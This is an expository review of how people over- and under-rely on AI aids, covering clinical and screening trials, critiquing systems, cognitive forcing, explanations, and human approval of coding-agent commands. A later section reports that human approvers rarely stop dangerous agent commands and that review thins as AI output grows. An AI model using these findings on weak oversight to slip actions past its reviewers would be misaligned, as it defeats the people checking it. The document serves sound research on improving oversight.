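### How the results fit together

People can use AI both too much and too little, so these studies don't necessarily disagree. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people with AI did better on average than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

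Goh and colleagues' result fits the last part of this pattern, because GPT-4 alone outscored the physicians, but most of that advantage disappeared when physicians used it. The physicians gained less from the AI than people in the average experiment did. PreA is hard to compare with these results because the trial did not measure how often the doctors or the chatbot reached the right diagnosis. The experiments in the meta-analysis date from before mid-2023, so few of them involved chatbots like today's.

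Sánchez's review, published in October 2026, distinguishes between bounded detection tasks and open-ended diagnosis. AI has improved doctors' performance in bounded detection tasks, such as finding cancers on mammograms, but the review includes only one randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis, by Goh and colleagues. The review's conclusion about open-ended diagnosis may not last, because a single author chose the studies and the search ended before Cusacovich and colleagues published their more favourable result.

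The evidence on detection is much stronger. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard screening, in which two readers examine the images. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 per cent.

MASAI also offers some evidence on errors of omission. If readers took the lack of an AI flag as a sign that a breast was healthy, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, though the uncertainty ranges from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Some readers may still have missed cancers because the AI did not flag them, as readers seem to have done with the older detection software, but such misses do not appear to have outweighed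 the extra cancers found. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

### Old findings and more accurate aids

Experiments with AI have clearly reproduced the finding that people follow wrong advice they could have rejected. Both experts and novices do this, and so do people with training in AI. Researchers have again found that an aid can raise average performance while causing new errors, and that people often underuse good advice. Rewarding accuracy has helped more than attempts to hold pilots accountable did, but wrong advice still did considerable harm.

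The findings about monitoring have been tested much less with AI. The experiment on missed gauge faults depended on people watching a steady system while busy with other tasks. None of these experiments with AI asked people to supervise a model for weeks and notice the one time it failed. They also did not test whether alternating between good and bad performance keeps people alert, or how well people take over when a model they have relied on for months stops working.

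Failures were also far more common in the experiments than they should be in a good product. The advice was wrong for about a quarter of the mammograms, half of the reasoning problems and nearly all of the film questions. In the older research, people were worse at catching failures when failures were rare. If the same holds for AI, people at work will catch a smaller share of a model's errors than people in these experiments did.

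High accuracy can more than make up for a user's complacency. Suppose an aid handles 10,000 cases and is right in 80 per cent of them. Its user sees errors often, so he stays alert and corrects 30 per cent of them, which leaves 1,400. A better aid is right in 99 per cent of cases, but its user has relaxed and corrects only 10 per cent of the errors, which leaves 90. The better aid then leads to more harm only if its average remaining error is more than about 16 times as serious. That could happen if its errors fall mostly in rare and dangerous cases, or if the same error is repeated in many places and nobody notices.

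Checking also becomes less productive. The first user catches 600 errors in 10,000 checks, and the second catches 10. If the second user wrongly overruled 1 per cent of the aid's right answers, that would add about ten times as many errors as the checks catch. Users of an aid this accurate would do better to check only the cases in which it is likely to fail, but the developers of a learned model may not be able to identify them.

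## Designs that help users catch an aid's mistakes

A designer can arrange the work so that users are more likely to notice an aid's failures, even when nobody can list the cases in which it will fail. The most thorough change is to let the person work first. In a *critiquing system*, the person solves the problem and the computer comments on apparent errors, instead of proposing an answer for the person to judge.

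### Critics in the blood bank

The route planner's designers had seen pilots consider less when given a finished route. Some of them then tried critiquing in blood banks, where technologists look for antibodies in a patient's blood that would attack a donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with a panel of test cells that carry known markers and records which cells react. If a cell carries a marker and doesn't react, the patient probably lacks the antibody to that marker, so the technologist rules out that antibody. The remaining antibodies should explain all the reactions.

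A weak antibody may not react visibly with every cell that carries its marker, so a program that rules out an antibody after one negative result will sometimes discard the right answer.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared two uses of such a program in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists (*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, a 1990s paper that its journal put online in 2020). In one version, technologists could ask the computer to complete parts of the analysis. In the other, they did the analysis themselves while the computer watched for mistakes and commented on them. The version that completed subtasks led to 29 per cent more errors than the one that critiqued, even though technologists chose when to ask for its help.

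The pilot compared two aids with each other, so it could not show whether critiquing was better than no aid. A later experiment tested this with four cases and a control group that had no decision support. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reports that the technologists with the critic misdiagnosed significantly fewer cases. The fuller account, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), reports that critiquing eliminated misdiagnoses in three of the four cases.

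The computer's knowledge was not fully adequate for the remaining case. Technologists with the critic still tended to do better than those without it, but the 1995 paper reports this only as a trend, so it could be due to chance. Even no difference would have been a good result, because when the icing aids in Sarter and Schroeder's study were wrong, pilots did worse than pilots with no aid. Still, this is only one case, and the researchers already knew about the weakness involved, as they did with the storms over Texas.

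Guerlain and colleagues' explanation is that technologists who have just ruled out an antibody themselves know why they did so and can compare that reason with the computer's warning, while those who receive a completed analysis have no reasons of their own to compare it with.

An invented example shows how a critic can reduce errors on some cases and add them on others. Suppose technologists working alone make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. The critic objects to 80 of the errors and to 45 of the 900 right answers. If the technologists correct 72 of the 80 errors but give in to 9 of the 45 false objections, 37 errors remain. On unusual cases, suppose the same critic objects to only 10 of the errors and to 270 of the right answers. If the technologists respond to its objections at the same rates, they correct 9 errors but change 54 right answers to wrong ones, and end up with 145 errors instead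 of 100.

The second critic does harm, but users can notice it, because a competent technologist has good reason to suspect a critic that flags nearly a third of their work. The users of the route planner got no such signal.

### What a critic costs

Because the person does the whole job, critiquing doesn't save the labour that usually justifies buying an aid. But it preserves the practice that Bainbridge thought automation would take away. The computer also has to be able to follow the work. In the blood bank it could, because technologists marked up their analysis on the screen. If a pilot plans a route by looking out of the window and thinking, a critic has nothing to comment on until the plan is finished.

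A software critic that stays silent until the user asks for an evaluation may comment too late to be useful. *Embedding Computer-Based Critics*, a paper about software for designers, describes a study of such critics. People often asked only when they thought they had finished, and by then fixing the problem was no longer practical. A critic that interrupts can catch the error earlier, but it also interrupts people who took an unusual step deliberately.

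The mammography readers seem to have taken a missing mark as reassurance, and a technologist could be reassured in the same way when a critic makes no comment. Some people may also work less carefully if they expect the computer to catch their slips, and their own analysis protects them only as long as they do it properly.

### A critic in Kenyan clinics

Critics are much easier to build with language models, which can read ordinary notes. AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, checks what a clinician types into the patient's record and warns of possible mistakes. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi heard a whooshing sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart problem. She credited the tool and said she would have missed the sound on any other day.

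In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied AI Consult in live care, across 39,849 visits. OpenAI reports that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. AI Consult uses an OpenAI model, and OpenAI staff helped to write the study.

In a later randomized trial, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues measured patient outcomes (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with or without the tool at 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of the patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of the others. The two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. After adjustment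 for this and for differences between officers, the estimate favoured the tool, but not significantly. It was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

The officers' work did improve. Experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the tool. Most patients in primary care recover whether or not the plan was ideal, so better decisions could easily change outcomes too little for the trial to detect.

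The trial also recorded how officers responded to criticism. The experts examined 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought 716 of these responses were unjustified. Only 82 of the alerts gave neutral or bad advice, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice.

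The visible weakness in this trial was underuse, which a clinic manager worried only about automation bias would have missed. Having already examined the patient and written a plan gives an officer grounds to resist a bad objection from the aid, but it can also make a good one easier to dismiss.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can keep an aid that proposes answers but change when the user sees those answers. One method, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*, adds a step that makes the user think before accepting advice. It comes from medicine, where a checklist or "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis. The word "Verify" beside each instruction had no effect on Skitka's students, who could ignore it. A forcing step is harder to ignore because it holds the advice back until the user has done something or some time has passed.

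Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran the best-known test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were widely used. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something that tasted similar but contained less. A simulated AI suggested replacements and listed the expected carbohydrate reduction and similarity of flavour for each. In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and recommended replacing the wrong ingredient.

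Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. Others faced one of three forcing steps. They answered the question first and could then revise their answer, waited 30 seconds while seeing a message that the AI was processing the image, or clicked a button if they wanted to see the advice. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| Questions | No AI (%) | Advice shown at once (%) | Forcing step (%) |
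|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| All questions | 42 | 56 | 57 |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled accuracy when the AI was wrong, but people still did far worse on those questions than people who had no AI. When the AI chose the wrong ingredient to remove, people removed it 48 per cent of the time with forcing, compared with 64 per cent when the advice appeared at once.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures in the table imply that, when it was right, people answered correctly about 72 per cent of the time with immediate advice and about 67 per cent with a forcing step. This difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance, but it would explain why the gain on questions where the AI was wrong barely showed in overall accuracy.

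The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to think that committing to an answer works better than a short wait. A button may be the weakest choice, since most people in Marcoccia's film quiz asked the chatbot whenever they could.

### Who dislikes forcing, and who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that helped them most. People who liked and trusted the system more did tend to do worse when it was wrong. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95, compared with 2.64), but trust in the system and willingness to use it did not differ significantly between designs. The online task lasted only fifteen minutes, however, and a doctor who had to wait 30 seconds for every suggestion, all day, might object more strongly.

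They also used a short questionnaire to measure how much each person enjoys mental effort, which psychologists call *need for cognition*, and concluded that forcing helped high scorers more. That was true for the complete answer, which needed both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, high scorers improved from 2 to 11 per cent on the complete answer, while low scorers went from 3 to 6, which was not a significant change. But the two groups gained about equally on the choice of which ingredient to remove, where high scorers went from 8 to 29 per cent and low scorers from 9 to 26. Forcing seems to have made both groups look at the plate again, and the high scorers were perhaps more willing to continue with the harder part of the problem.

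### Later tests of forcing

Forcing steps have not always worked since. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in chatbot conversations, describes a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. A second look helps if the answer is visible, as it was on the plate. Predicting violence is hard even with unlimited time, so a person who pauses to think may find no reason to overrule the AI.

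People's confidence in their first answer also matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which 27 people answered a puzzle and then learned that the AI disagreed. The odds that they would switch fell by about 42 per cent for each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale. If 60 per cent of people switched at one level of confidence, about 47 per cent would switch at the next. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the pattern was not just due to confident people knowing more. If this pattern holds, having people answer first would lead confident people to resist good advice as well as bad. However, the researchers looked for the pattern only after running the study, and the sample was small.

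It is also unclear how forcing would fit into a chat. In most of the experiments, people made one decision at a time and received the advice once. A conversation with a chatbot can contain dozens of answers, and a user who had to write down their own view before each one would probably give up. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance. People check an aid least under conditions such as heavy workload, so a badly placed step could lead them to check less.

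### Offering more than one answer

A designer can also offer contrasting answers for the user to compare. Layton and colleagues suggested this for the route planner but did not test it. In Case 3, comparing two routes might have led pilots to consider how the storms on either side of the eastern route could grow. But they might instead have compared the routes by fuel and forecast turbulence, where the eastern one looked better.

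A present-day version is to ask several AI models. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made 50 predictions, saw advice from a panel of AIs after each one, and could then change their answer. Such a panel can add pressure to conform as well as information. If three models are each wrong in 10 per cent of cases and err independently, they will all be wrong in 1 case in 1,000. If they were trained on much the same data, they may all be wrong in nearly 1 case in 10, and the user will see them agree each time. Agreement of this kind between the two devices on the Royal Majesty kept the autopilot's alarm from sounding.

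### When an explanation helps

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether an AI's explanations help people catch its mistakes, as many designers have hoped. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Participants judged the tone of reviews and answered law-school admission questions, using AI that was about as accurate as they were so that each could in principle correct the other. They did better with the AI than without it, but adding explanations didn't improve their results further.

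Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI, which highlighted its path in some conditions. Checking a highlighted path takes less time than solving a large maze. According to *AI Watchdog*'s summary of the five studies, which had 731 participants in total, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

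The two results are consistent if people, like Moray's ideal observer, check only when it is worth the effort. Here, a user who finds an error must also solve the problem. Suppose the aid is wrong with probability *q*, and, in the same units, a wrong answer does harm *L*, checking takes effort *V* and solving takes effort *S*. Checking is then worthwhile if *V* is less than *q*(*L* − *S*).

If *q* is 0.2, *L* is 10 and *S* is 6, checking is worth at most 0.8 units of effort. An explanation that lowers the effort from 3 to 0.5 would make it sensible to check, but one that lowers it only to 2 would not, and the user might take its presence as a sign of quality. With a better aid, where *q* is 0.01, checking is worth only 0.04 units, so the explanation would have to make an error almost obvious. Checking is worth more when a mistake causes a larger loss, and Vasconcelos and colleagues found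 that people's reliance also responded to the rewards on offer.

Most explanations are harder to check than a path through a maze. When a chatbot gives reasons for a diagnosis, the doctor has more to read and may need to check each reason too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers as they judged teaching material, and found that wrong AI suggestions misled both groups, whether the suggestions came as a label, with written reasoning or with highlighted text. With the label alone, tutors were wrong on 66 per cent of the questions the AI got wrong, and online workers on about 76 per cent. Highlighting the relevant text made no notable difference.

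*AI Watchdog* describes a study in which partial solutions, which leave the user to finish the work, reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. The effort account predicts this result, because a complete solution leaves less for the user to work out when checking the answer.

An explanation can also leave out the same information as the answer. If the route planner had given reasons for its eastern route, those reasons would have been based on the same forecast as the route.

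### Showing how confident the aid is

A confidence display shows the user which answers to check. This would be valuable for an accurate aid, whose errors are too rare to justify checking everything. Suppose an aid gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000 and marks 50 answers as uncertain, including 15 of the wrong ones. A user who checks only those 50 could catch three-quarters of the errors by examining a twentieth of the answers.

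Buçinca and colleagues tested a simple design in which users saw how confident the simulated AI was when it was uncertain, along with the usual explanation. These users did not do significantly better than those who saw only the explanation. Users can learn from a percentage that an answer may be wrong, but not what to look for. If they can't find the error, they still have to choose between the aid's uncertain answer and their own.

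The display's usefulness depends on how accurately the aid estimates its own uncertainty. In the example, the 950 unmarked answers contain just 5 errors, so a user could reasonably accept them all. But if the aid is later used on cases unlike those it learned from, it may give wrong answers with high confidence, and the display will leave them unmarked. A user who has learned to check only the marked answers will be less likely to catch these errors than a user with no display, who spreads checks across marked and unmarked cases alike. A display that had worked well for months could therefore lead to the same kind of omission error as an alarm, in which the user misses a problem because nothing flagged it.

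### Practising with failures

Training can also teach users what to expect. Warnings alone have done little, and a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Qazi's first trial from bad advice. Researchers in Berlin tried letting people experience failures while training on the simulated spacecraft life-support system.

In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid gave some trainees wrong diagnoses, while the others only heard that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the evidence that they made fewer commission errors is much weaker. Five of the 24 participants accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end. With 12 people in each group, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five had been in the group that experienced no failures in training.

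*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, also 2008) reports a companion experiment on a different kind of failure, in which the aid missed faults. In training, 23 engineering students used an aid that raised an alarm when it detected a fault and then proposed a diagnosis. For about half of the students, the aid missed two of the ten training faults. For the rest, it detected all ten, but they were warned that it might not always do so.

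The students then ran the system for 100 minutes with 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly but missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. While no alarm was showing, students who had experienced missed faults looked up about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 for the others. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18 per cent of the students who had experienced misses failed to respond in time, compared with 80 per cent of those who had only been warned.

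This is one of the largest effects of any remedy for omission errors, although each group had only about a dozen people. It had nearly vanished by the second missed fault, when the rates were 18 and 22 per cent. By then the students in the second group had also experienced a missed fault, and they seem to have learned about as much from that one real failure as the others had from the training. The trained students benefited by learning this before a failure mattered.

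The training had no effect on how students dealt with wrong advice. Both groups checked about 60 per cent of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. Overall, 74 per cent of students accepted the wrong diagnosis, with little difference between the groups. Most of those who accepted it had checked too few readings, but a fifth had opened every reading that could have shown them the error.

Experience of wrong diagnoses had the opposite effect. Bahner and colleagues recall that in the laboratory's earlier work, it made people check diagnoses more but did not make them watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing. People learned to distrust the specific function that had failed. Lee and See would call this high specificity, and it's a sensible way to treat an aid whose parts vary in quality. Training therefore needs to include failures of each function, and a general lesson that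 "the computer can be wrong" may not carry over from one function to the next.

### What each measure gains and loses

A remedy that makes people reject more advice will make them reject more wrong advice, even if it doesn't improve their judgement. A fair test therefore has to count rejections of both wrong and right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this by separating corrective overrides, in which a person rejects wrong advice, from detrimental ones, in which they reject right advice. A fair test also has to measure time.

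Suppose a remedy raises a person's accuracy by *G* percentage points when the aid is wrong and lowers it by *H* points when the aid is right. If the aid is wrong in a share *q* of cases, overall accuracy changes by *qG* − (1 − *q*)*H*. For the forcing steps, *G* was 19 and *H* about 5. They therefore raised overall accuracy by about 1 point when the aid was wrong in a quarter of cases, as the table showed, but would lower it by nearly 4 points if the aid were wrong in 5 per cent.

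Forcing would then be worthwhile only if following wrong advice did about five times as much harm as rejecting right advice. That ratio is plausible for a false engine-fire warning but not for a recipe. The estimate of *H* is uncertain, and people might respond differently to a better aid. The 30-second wait would also add five minutes to every ten decisions.

The other measures are harder to score because most of the studies counted only part of what the score needs. The students trained with missed faults looked up about a third more readings, which took attention from their other tasks, and the experiment did not report whether they also rejected more correct diagnoses. Explanations that raise acceptance of all advice, as in Bansal's experiments, have a negative *G* and a negative *H*. They could still raise the average score of people using a very accurate aid while making its errors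 more dangerous.

Critiquing has the best results on errors, but the blood-bank studies compared a critic only with no aid or with one that did part of the work on request. They did not test it against an aid that made the diagnosis alone. In Kenya, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without the tool, so its criticism took little extra time. The main problem there was that officers did not follow some of its good advice.

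In nearly all these experiments, the researchers also planned the aid's failures. Buçinca and colleagues chose which ingredient their AI would overlook. The Berlin team scheduled every fault that the aid would miss, and Vasconcelos and colleagues controlled their AI's output for each maze. The results therefore show how people deal with errors that an experimenter anticipated, not with the unanticipated errors that brittleness involves.

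Some remedies depend on that foresight more than others. Trainers can only rehearse failures that somebody has imagined, and the life-support students did not extend their caution even to another function of the same aid. A confidence display helps only if the aid can detect that a case is unusual. But people who work out an answer before seeing the computer's can use knowledge that the designer left out, without having to know in advance what that will be. This is a good argument for critiquing and for answering first, but the closest thing to a test of it is the fourth blood-bank case, which the researchers chose because they knew what the computer lacked.

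The Kenyan trial is the main exception, since nobody planted its errors. The review of 1,000 alerts covered only cases in which the tool had flagged a problem, but the separate review of notes from 2,000 visits could also reveal mistakes the tool had missed. Even that review relied on the officers' notes, so if an officer did not hear a heart murmur or did not record it, neither the tool nor the experts could have detected it.

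## When human approval is the safeguard

Critiquing and answering first both rely on the person doing the work, but an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with many steps, does the work itself. A programmer who asks an agent to fix a bug may be left only to approve or refuse a finished change of several hundred lines, or a series of requests for permission to run commands.

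Approving an agent's work combines several conditions that make people miss errors. There are many items and few of them are wrong, which made failures harder to catch in the monitoring experiments. Each item gets only seconds or minutes of attention. The reviewer also took no part in producing the result, so they have no reasoning of their own to compare with the agent's, whereas the blood-bank technologists knew why they had ruled out an antibody.

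### Clicking through permission requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 per cent of its permission requests. The users weren't necessarily careless, because nearly all the commands may have been safe. Anthropic therefore tested how many dangerous commands people would stop.

The test involved 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Testers stopped it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

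At that rate, approval takes a lot of the user's time for each dangerous request it stops. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, 1 in 1,000 of them is dangerous, and the user spends 15 seconds reading each request. The user sees a dangerous request once every five working days, after a little over four hours of reading, and stops one for about every 31 hours of reading on average.

An automated check, which reads each command and blocks those it classifies as risky, stopped 89 per cent of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default for most individual and small-team users. The company was testing its own product. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones the check would block. The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own code. But many real users don't look at the commands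 at all, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests turned off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains, and a user who sees only the script's name cannot judge that code by reading the request more carefully.

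Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it proposed, compared with 3 per cent of its individual requests. Taste probably explains some of the difference, since a user can dislike a sound plan. But a plan also describes the intended result, which the user can compare with what they wanted.

### How often an agent should ask

With fewer approval requests, users would have more attention for each one. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, worked out when an agent should stop for confirmation to save the user time. They first watched eight people deal with agents' mistakes. The participants typically looked at the final result, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest.

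Checking every step takes time even when nothing is wrong. A single check at the end takes less time, but an early mistake may have spoiled every step after it. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95 per cent of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60 per cent of the time. For each possible gap between checks, the model adds the time spent checking to the expected time for finding and redoing mistakes. It picks the schedule with the lowest total, which has fewer checks when the agent is more reliable.

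In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, checks scheduled this way reduced the time to finish a task by about 14 per cent, compared with a single check at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred them.

The model assumes that a person who checks will see whether anything is wrong, but the first eight participants missed an error in 5 of their 40 trials. If people also look less carefully as requests accumulate, as Anthropic's results suggest, the best schedule has fewer checks than the model recommends. The model also assumes that the agent can fix every mistake by redoing the work. An agent can't restore a customer's only records after deleting them, so it should ask before an irreversible step even if asking wastes time on average.

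### More code than people can read

Reviewers of finished work face a similarly large volume of work. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code). In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a study of 802 developers there, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found that the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026.

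The company's total volume of changes grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The changes were also longer, with a median of 61 lines instead of 35. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89 | 68 |
| A human review with a written comment | 39 | 21 |
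| Human approval without comment | about 50 | about 50 |
| An automated AI review | about 19 | about 84 |

Even so, the share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. He and colleagues reasonably treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it is much weaker evidence that the remaining review works.

Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem with it, so the revert rate does not reflect undiscovered security holes or code that works but will be hard to maintain. Rare faults would barely affect the rate even if developers found them all. If lighter review doubled the share of changes with serious flaws from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, the revert rate would rise by only 0.05 percentage points.

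A steady share also has several possible explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, the automated reviewers may now catch them, or AI may write code with fewer of them. All of these could have changed together at one company, so it is not possible to separate them using its records.

Public software projects also show less human review, though how much less depends on which contributors are counted. In projects from 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that another person had formally reviewed about 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI. The rate for changes with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. Among heavy automators, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell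 from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, so they had less review than others even before they had agents. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in another collection received no review.

Automated reviewers add some reading for developers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Using AI for review did not remove their difficulties with review volume, although teams that were already struggling may have been the most likely to adopt it.

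### Correcting some errors more than others

People who do review an item may correct errors in one direction more than the other. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right. The list justified an 8 for half the teachers, which made the mark too harsh, and a 2 for the rest, which made it too lenient.

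When teachers saw a mark that was too harsh, their own marks were an average of 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22 per cent. When the mark they saw was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

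The teachers therefore let a harsh mark stand more readily when it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took strictness as a sign of competence. But the researchers asked for the teachers' opinions of the grader only after the marking, so some answers may have been justifications of decisions already made.

The label had a small effect compared with the mark itself. Even when teachers believed a colleague was responsible, they left nearly half of the three-point error in place, although the evidence against it was on the same page. But no real student's grade depended on the answer, and each teacher marked only one exercise. If an AI made both kinds of error equally often, a school that looked only at average marks would hardly notice, because the errors left after review would nearly cancel out.

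A reviewer can also intervene too much, by changing work that was right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI model with groups of three people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was lying. The groups were right and the model wrong on 12.7 per cent of the questions, but the reverse was true on 15.5 per cent. Replacing the model's answer with the group's at every disagreement would have lowered accuracy from 65.3 to 62.5 per cent. Using the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78 per cent, but none of the methods that Shi and colleagues tested for choosing between the two answers consistently came close.

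### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, border control and asylum.

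These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act days earlier, partly because the technical standards were late. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy, since Skitka's students still followed 43 per cent of wrong instructions after learning about it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can supply a clear screen, but the employer decides how long a reviewer has for each case. The requirement for effective oversight may be a stronger remedy, because a provider would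 find it hard to call oversight effective if its reviewers stopped only one dangerous action in seven.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green's objection was more basic: people mostly cannot do the job these policies give them, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and shift blame for errors from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green proposed requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to submit both to public review.

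Whether a weak reviewer does good or harm depends on what would happen without one. Suppose an agency's system makes 100 harmful errors a year and its reviewer catches 15. If the agency would use the system anyway, the reviewer prevents 15 errors. But if the agency adopted the system only because a reviewer made it seem safe, and its staff would have made 40 errors working alone, then the 85 errors the reviewer misses are 45 more than the agency would otherwise have had.

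Another reason to keep a person involved is that someone with authority to overrule the system can hear an appeal and answer for the decision. That person may also have information the system lacks. Some of the Greek teachers, for example, asked whether an AI could allow for a student's illness. Repealing the rules would not in itself stop agencies from using bad systems, and could leave nobody able to intervene. The rules could be kept while meeting Green's demand for evidence, which would give them a test that awareness alone does not provide.

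### Testing reviewers with planted errors

An organisation can test its review process by planting known errors among ordinary work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that get through before they do harm. The test also needs items known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

If reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 per cent. The test therefore can't distinguish reviewers who miss about half of all errors from reviewers who miss one in eight. If they catch 140 of 200, the interval narrows to about 63 to 76 per cent.

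The rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose they caught 35 real errors during the test. If that was 70 per cent of the total, there were 50 real errors and they missed 15. With the wider interval, the number missed could be anywhere from about 5 to 41, even before allowing for chance in the 35.

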